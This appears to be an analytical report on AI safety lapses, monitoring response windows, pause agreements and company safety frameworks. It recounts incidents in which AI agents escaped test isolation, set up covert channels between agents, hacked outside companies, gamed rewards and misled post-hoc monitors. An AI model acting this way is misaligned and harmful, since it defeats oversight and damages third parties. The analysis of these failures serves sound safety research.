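A reversible lapse can become irreversible if it lasts long enough. Suppose that without proper security, the hazard of somebody stealing the weights is 0.1 per month. The chance of theft is 0.3 percent if the company restores its security within a day and 26 percent if it takes three months. How quickly a company notices a lapse and responds can therefore matter more than how often lapses occur.

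### Secret advances and the time to respond

Some lapses are deliberate. Suppose a leading country and a follower agree to pause development, and the follower secretly resumes. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan defines the leader's *response window* as the time the follower needs to reach the leader's frozen level of capability, minus the time the leader needs to restart. If the leader finds out within this window, it can restart while it is still ahead.

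In Gan's example, a 36-month mutual pause with safety research lowers the risk of a catastrophe in either country from 80 to 2.3 percent, if the first country to finish afterwards ends the danger for both. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more to use. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheats after one year, and 5.7 months if it cheats after two, although the visible gap in capability stays the same throughout.

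An inspection system that takes ten months to detect a secret programme is therefore fast enough if the follower cheats at the start of the pause, but more than a month too slow if the follower cheats after a year.

Faster detection costs money, and the countries will spend only a limited amount on it. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. If inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability q, cheating is worth 1.0q + 3.2(1 - q) on average. A country therefore complies if q is at least 32 percent.

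If inspectors find cheating at a steady rate of m per month, the chance that they do so within a window of w months is 1 - exp(-mw). Reaching 32 percent requires mw to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and each gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so neither will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056 per month. The shortest window that still allows an agreement is therefore

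w = 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months

Gan calls this the *critical window*. The follower's window falls below it after month 18.9, when the countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Changing the assumptions moves that date:

| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
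| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer, which raises the payoff from cooperating to about 2.6, makes cheating less tempting, and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. With half-price monitoring, the length of the pause sets the limit of 31.8 months, after which the scheduled restart would arrive before a cheat could catch up.

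The example shows when cheating stops being worthwhile, which is a much weaker standard than preventing it. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. At the start of the pause, even the most monitoring that both countries would pay for catches only 49 percent of cheats in time. Lowering a cheat's chance of success to 10 percent would require more than three times that much monitoring.

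The dates also depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. When Gan instead uses the high risk of a race from the rest of the model, a race is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so the follower has no reason to fear a response. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is survivable enough to make the leader's threat to restart credible, but the agreement holds only until month 10.4.

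It is also unclear whether overtaking the leader's frozen models would decide the outcome. In Gan's model, even if the follower cheats from the start and the leader waits out the full pause, the leader still finishes first. The response window matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to disable its rival's programme.

Companies face a similar problem because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes abandoning pacing more tempting. For a company's own lapses, the response window is the time before the harm becomes irreversible. The incidents of 2026 suggest that this window could be days or even hours.

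### The OpenAI incident

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking part in internal cybersecurity tests and got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had left out many of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and its monitors, which check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, did not cover these tests.

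According to a technical report by OpenAI, the trouble had started two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a message for other agents on a shared internal service. The agents were supposed to work separately. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around then. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a test and to the agents' messages, but advised that the test did not need to stop.

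OpenAI took the affected service offline on 5 July, after an outage, and resumed cybersecurity tests two days later. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to make the connection the next day.

The 54 days between the first unauthorised internet access and the alert on 19 July give a rough sense of how long a lapse can last. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI agrees that, in hindsight, it should have responded faster to some early signals. In May it had some of the information it needed, but the leaders responsible for the July response did not understand what the messages between agents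 meant.

In the running example, if one developer's whole practice lapsed for 54 days during the last 3 months, the risk would rise from 12.9 to 27.6 percent. The same kind of lapse for 11 days, the time from 8 to 19 July, would raise it to 16.2 percent. If the affected tests accounted for only a tenth of the developer's hazard, the 54-day lapse would raise the risk to 14.5 percent.

OpenAI later tested its models with the instructions and software from its customer version, and found that these could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. If that held for catastrophic behaviour too, leaving out these protections would multiply the hazard by 100, compared with ten in the running example. But the test covered only one kind of behaviour, and OpenAI already knew what to look for when it ran the test.

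Agents can also act much faster than the people supervising them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of work at OpenAI for METR, with help from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the findings that about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July. The agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

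OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The alert would have prevented the attack only if staff had acted on it in that time. In June and July, eight days passed between the first security alert and the decision to take the affected service offline. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

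OpenAI could reverse much of the damage to its own systems. It removed accounts the agents had created, rebuilt the servers they had compromised, and shut down the model that was mainly responsible. Hugging Face replaced stolen passwords and keys. But the agents had also downloaded private code and copied a small amount of private data into a public dataset, and nobody can be sure of recovering information that others may have seen.

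OpenAI's first repair, clearing the agents' messages in early July, also failed to change their behaviour, and by 8 July they had built a new way to communicate. The model responsible had trained while the earlier messages and internet access were available, and OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. Restoring a safeguard may therefore not end the danger if a model learned harmful behaviour while the safeguard was missing.

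If a company notices such learning quickly, it may be able to reverse it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a training run in February in which a model began to game its rewards. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the training tasks, and resumed from a version saved before the behaviour appeared. If it had noticed the problem later, it would have had to discard more training, and it might already have used the model elsewhere.

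### The incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to look for similar problems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and found three incidents by the next day. Its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside company's testing system had left them connected.

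The earliest of the three incidents dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything either. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar in the US Congress objected that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Most of the delay seems to have come from not looking, since Anthropic found the incidents quickly once it looked.

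In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first scan had left out. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

An irreversible lapse can be brief. In one of the incidents, a model published a harmful software package that was publicly available for about an hour before the host's automatic security systems removed it. By then the package had run on 15 real systems and given the model access to a security company's infrastructure. Removing it prevented further downloads but could not undo what had already happened.

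More monitoring would have helped, though not in every case. Anthropic later found that its new real-time monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. Other monitors, which check records afterwards, missed the harmful package because they treated the model's written reasoning that it was working in a simulation as true. If the same mistaken reasoning can mislead both a model and its monitor, the model's own judgment and the monitor are less independent safeguards than they appear.

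Other lapses at Anthropic involved safeguards on the use of its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises a risk report Anthropic published in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated the models' answers. The fault also switched off the usual records of flagged conversations. About 50,000 people had access, but Anthropic later reviewed the raw transcripts and found no clear misuse.

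Separately, some contractors used a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work. They had access to one of Anthropic's most capable models for about two weeks, again without the biological filters. An outsider told Anthropic, which contained the problem within 90 minutes. Nobody had taken the model's weights, so Anthropic could end the access completely.

### What the incidents show about lapse rates

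None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and they all happened before the critical period began. They are useful to the model mainly as evidence of how often safeguards fail and how long the failures last.

OpenAI and Anthropic have described at least four separate lapses that occurred between May 2025 and July 2026. One was in the isolation of OpenAI's agents, and three were at Anthropic, in its outside testing, its biological filters and its control of contractors' access. That is about one lapse per company every seven or eight months. At that rate, three developers would have about seven lapses in 18 months, and the chance that at least one began in the last three months would be about 70 percent.

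That estimate is very rough. These companies are in the count because they disclosed lapses, so the rate could be lower elsewhere. It could also be higher, since other companies may not have looked as carefully. The count also depends on what qualifies as a lapse, because a missing filter on one platform is much less serious than the complete absence of a safety practice. Both companies have since tightened their controls, but more capable models may find new ways around them.

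The incidents provide even less evidence about how often a lapse leads to catastrophe. If each of the four had carried a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, there would still have been about a 6 percent chance of avoiding one in all four. The real chance per lapse was surely far lower with the models of the time, but it could rise considerably as models improve. A record of harmless lapses before the critical period therefore cannot show that similar lapses will be harmless during it.

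The length of these lapses may be more informative than their number. The biological filters were missing for 11 months, and months passed before Anthropic found the incidents in its tests. If detection took that long near the end of the critical period, a lapse could last through all 3 months that contain most of the danger.

Companies could improve these estimates by publishing when each lapse began, when they noticed it and when they restored the safeguard, even for lapses that did no harm. They would also need to report how much of their work the safeguard normally covered. Six harmful runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but four of the six involved the same target, and only some of the runs had an open internet connection. Without knowing how many did, nobody can tell whether such failures are rare or whether most of the models never had the opportunity to cause harm.

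## How much adoption there is and how well it works

The running example assumes that a practice removes 90 percent of an adopter's hazard. For real companies, estimates of coverage and efficacy need evidence, and most of the public evidence is documents describing what companies intend to do. These plans lower the risk only if the companies follow them and the practices work.

### From a written policy to lower risk

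Let s be the share of unprotected hazard at companies that have a policy, and f the fraction of that hazard for which they actually follow it. Coverage is then sf, and the remaining hazard is

H = H₀ (1 - s f e)

Suppose all three developers have a policy that they apply to 70 percent of their hazard (f), and it removes half of the hazard where they apply it (e). The cumulative hazard falls by 35 percent, which lowers the risk from 75 to 59 percent in the high case and from 25 to 17 percent in the low case. If f could be anywhere from 50 to 90 percent and e from 20 to 90 percent, the risk in the high case could range from 71 down to 23 percent, even though every developer has a policy.

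Anyone can estimate s by reading the policies and judging how dangerous each company's systems are. Estimating f requires internal records of how much training and internal use took place with the safeguards on. Even companies can be wrong about this. For example, OpenAI's monitors did not cover the tests from which its agents escaped.

Estimating e requires experiments with and without the practice. Suppose testers try to get a model to do something dangerous, making 100 attempts without a safeguard and 100 with it, and succeed 20 times without it and twice with it. The best estimate of efficacy is 90 percent, but the result is consistent with anything from about 58 to 98 percent. With 1,000 attempts each and the same success rates, the range narrows to 84 to 94 percent. More attempts do not help if real attackers try things that the testers never thought of, or if a model behaves better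 because it recognises the test.

### What the companies' frameworks contain

Sixteen AI companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will look for dangerous capabilities and what they will do about them. Four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares them:

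| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

A company that halts deployment can still train stronger models and use them internally, so the halt may do little to reduce the danger from AI research inside the company. Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions for halting deployment but not development.

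Even a promise to halt development may not apply to the catastrophe in question, which in the running example is an AI takeover. Meta and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, both promise this, but METR lists only chemical, biological and cyber threats for their frameworks. Only five of the twelve companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the start-up Magic) had both a condition for halting development and a threat category for autonomous AI or automated AI research. Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

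*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the same twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The team came from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0 percent, if it did not mention the matter, to 100 percent, for the highest possible standard. A partial treatment with few details earned 25 percent, and wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring, two others reviewed it, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

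The median overall score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. Stelling and colleagues then took the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion and combined them. A company that adopted all of these practices would score 54 percent, three times the median. The four parts of the assessment, which have equal weight, differ considerably:

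| Part of the assessment | Median | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Companies could apparently improve their governance a lot by copying each other. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and internal auditors, yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Risk analysis may be harder to improve, because nobody has yet developed good methods for some of it.

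Copying also has limits. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the company with the best score is outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as the frontier. A company with weaker models may find it easy to make an ambitious promise that it does not expect to have to keep.

The median score for measures against losing control of an AI system was 6 percent. This is lower than the overall score, and it is the result most relevant to a takeover. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do, which is understandable because nobody knows which measures would be enough.

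### Why a framework score is not efficacy

The formula can't give a meaningful risk estimate from these scores, because the criteria cover what a company has written down and not whether it works. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could score well for defining a capability threshold and still set the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model before release. Treating the scores as efficacy anyway would give a risk in the high case of 68 percent if all three developers were at 18 percent, and 47 percent if all three were at 54 percent.

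The score is also a weighted average, whereas the danger may depend on one or two items. A company with an excellent way of detecting deception in its models would score badly if it had no risk officer, auditor or board committee, while a company with all three could score well even if they had no useful safety work to supervise.

The scores also don't measure whether companies follow their frameworks. xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, although it had promised to share evaluation results. Other companies may do more than they have published. The version of Anthropic's policy that the team graded called for an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review helps to estimate f but provides almost no information about e.

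Different graders also reach different results. Google DeepMind and Meta score 20 and 21 percent in this assessment, but 20 and 5 percent in AI Lab Watch's. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also places Google DeepMind above Meta. Those two ratings give credit for things outside the frameworks, such as published safety research. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third in SaferAI's own assessment.

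Frameworks can also change quickly. In August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in much of its framework and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The final version also left out the specific capability thresholds in an earlier draft. Grok 4, released a month before the final version, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities. Google DeepMind's threshold for automated AI research once gave a doubling of the historical rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration, but the third version of its framework gives no figure. A coverage estimate based on an old framework may therefore be wrong. The 34 percent estimate for Anthropic, for example, describes a policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

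Laws now give companies some reason to keep their word. Under California's SB 53, large frontier developers must publish a framework that also covers models they use internally, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it. What counts as a violation is still unclear, and the fine is small for a company like OpenAI, which was seeking funding in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

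### Promises that depend on rivals

Several companies have reserved the right to do less if their competitors do less. Anthropic went furthest in its Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0, which dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Stelling and colleagues criticise other companies for weakening their commitments without explanation, but credit Anthropic with explaining its change at length.

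OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It says it would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's framework lets it consider how much risk a model would add beyond competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. Meta's most serious threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible.

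This reasoning is fairly strong for some kinds of misuse. If anyone can already get the same help with a cyberattack from an unprotected model, a second company prevents little harm by refusing to provide it. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control. Under the additive rule, a company that drops its safety practice adds the same hazard whether its rivals are careful or careless, because a rival's unsafe model doesn't make the company's own model any less likely to escape.

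Two of the three developers might follow the practice under a clause that releases them if any rival does not follow it. The third developer's refusal would then raise the risk from 42.6 to 75 percent, because both of the others would stop. If they instead weakened their practices to 45 percent efficacy, the risk would be 62.1 percent, the same as with a single full adopter. Each company might say that its own step added little to an already dangerous situation.

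A company can also make a conditional pledge to do more once its rivals do, similar to the minimum-participation clauses in environmental treaties. Anthropic's separate list of measures for the whole industry could become the basis of such a pledge. It would need to specify which companies must take part, what they must do and who would check, because a general call for more care does not commit anyone to anything.

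### The White House Accord and the European code

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, and Trump called it "morally binding", as reported by Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes in detail:

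1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outsider assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal and external reviewers.

The Accord sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. The signatories also did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. They accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later. Amodei described the Accord as only "a start".

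These companies did not become adopters as soon as they signed. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they met officials on 3 December to set dates. They agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have a board committee meet by that same January date. If the critical period begins in 2027, as some forecasters expect, these controls might start only shortly before it.

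The six signatories do not account for equal shares of the hazard. Nvidia is mainly a chip company, though it also develops models. Microsoft and Amazon, which have their own frameworks, did not sign. Nvidia and Meta release the weights of some of their models, and the Accord's controls do not reach downloaded copies. The Accord may still cover most of the American hazard, because it includes the companies with the most capable models.

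The European Union has gone further by making some duties compulsory. Its AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a company can show that it complies by following a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain standards, such as defining measurable tiers of risk. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first to sign, in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

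A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act, so the law covers more companies than the list of signatories suggests. But the Act mainly applies to models that companies offer in the EU, and it may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. This could be a large gap if an AI takeover begins inside a company.

Coverage is lowest among the followers, many of them Chinese. Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, was also not among the twelve companies with a framework. Outsiders have less evidence about these companies, which may have safeguards that they have not described in a framework. Chinese law also imposes its own requirements.

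With a lag of about six months, these companies could reach dangerous capabilities well before an 18-month critical period ended, so this gap in coverage matters even if every leading company adopts the safety practices.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The clearest new source of evidence about f and e is a group of outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, partly because some of it could help malicious people, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and share their conclusions.

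NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks and needs approval to publish.

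These terms followed a dispute. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, from two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve full reports. Both companies also choose their own evaluators, who may hesitate to annoy a company that might not invite them back.

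OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises their work:

- Apollo Research is looking for signs that models might secretly work against their developers.
- METR is assessing alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
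- Goodfire is analysing models during training.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but several researchers think the company has not delivered it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no established standards for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to staff who are not on OpenAI's approved list.

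Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but agrees that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. He also notes that OpenAI connected the programme to the White House Accord without mentioning the earlier, stronger pledge. Apollo says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it may publicly explain the limits of its access, which is a good sign because readers can then judge how much weight its conclusions deserve.

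Apollo's embedded assessment is four months long, and Transluce's is six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under Gan's profile, the first four months of the critical period contain less than 6 percent of the hazard, so a four-month assessment would have to come near the end to cover much of the hazard. A pilot before the critical period can still be useful if it leads to better safeguards or prepares people for longer assessments.

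An evaluator lowers the hazard only by changing what a company does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that evaluators notice 60 percent of dangerous problems, the company acts in time on half of those, and its action removes 80 percent of the danger. Efficacy is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 24 percent. If two of the three developers in the running example had such evaluators, a 75 percent risk would fall to 69 percent, and a 25 percent risk would fall to 21.5 percent. Access alone is not enough, because efficacy also depends on how the company responds. If the company always acted in time, efficacy would double without any increase in access.

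Evaluators may help more by measuring other practices than by catching problems themselves. For example, they could count how often monitoring was really in force, or compare internal test results with what later happened. Their published findings would replace some of the guesses about f and e.

### What the 2026 pauses can show

Companies' actions in 2026 are another kind of evidence. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent got past a filter on its internet access.

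Some rivals kept releasing models. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Meta, however, delayed a model over safety and security concerns. None of this shows how rivals responded to the pauses, because companies train and test a model for months before they release it. Meta may also have reacted to the incidents that led OpenAI to pause rather than to the pause itself.

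A two-week pause would reveal little about whether rivals speed up in response. Suppose rivals together normally release one major model every two weeks, with random timing. The chance of at least one release during the pause would be 63 percent if nobody reacted and 71 percent if rivals released models 25 percent faster. Even someone who knew the normal rate exactly would need to observe pauses totalling more than four years, enough time for about 110 releases at the normal rate, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase.

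The pauses show that a leading company can stop part of its training for a few weeks and survive commercially. They provide no evidence about a year-long pause, and almost none about the size or direction of leakage. A better measure of leakage would be how much computing power rivals spent on capability research before, during and after a pause. Evaluators inside several companies could collect that information without publishing the details.

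### DNA synthesis screening

Partial adoption has a longer history among companies that make DNA to order. Many check orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens and verify who is buying. This screening has been largely voluntary. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen, says they have about 80 percent of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. By that measure, screening is much more widely adopted than most AI safety practices.

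In 2023, the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested how well screening worked, with the FBI's approval. They placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus with 38 providers, and 36 filled them. The other two, about 5 percent, stopped the order. Because the sample was small, the true figure could be as high as about 18 percent, which is still far below the consortium's share of the market.

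The researchers in this test deliberately tried to evade screening, so the result does not show that screening is useless. Providers may well stop most people who make a cruder attempt. The efficacy of both screening and an AI model's safeguards depends on who is trying to cause harm, and a single number can hide the difference between a careless amateur and a skilled attacker.

Market share is also a poor measure of coverage when buyers can choose where to go. Suppose members hold 80 percent of the market and catch every dangerous order. Screening would stop 80 percent of dangerous buyers if they chose providers at random, in proportion to market share. But if every refused buyer then tried a company that did not screen, screening would stop almost none of them, though it would delay them and might alert the police. The same problem arises when an attacker can switch from a protected AI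 model to an unprotected one.

A later Microsoft-led study, published in *Science* in 2025, tested the screening software separately and found that several tools missed many toxins that AI had redesigned. After their developers updated them, the tools caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to remain harmful. This figure measures efficacy when a provider uses the updated software, not how many providers installed the update or what their staff do when the software flags an order.

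Esvelt's test comes closer to measuring the whole chain, because an order had to get past the provider's software and its staff. An AI regulator could test a company's agreement in a similar way by switching off a monitor at an unannounced time, in a setting where no harm could result, and recording how long the company took to notice.
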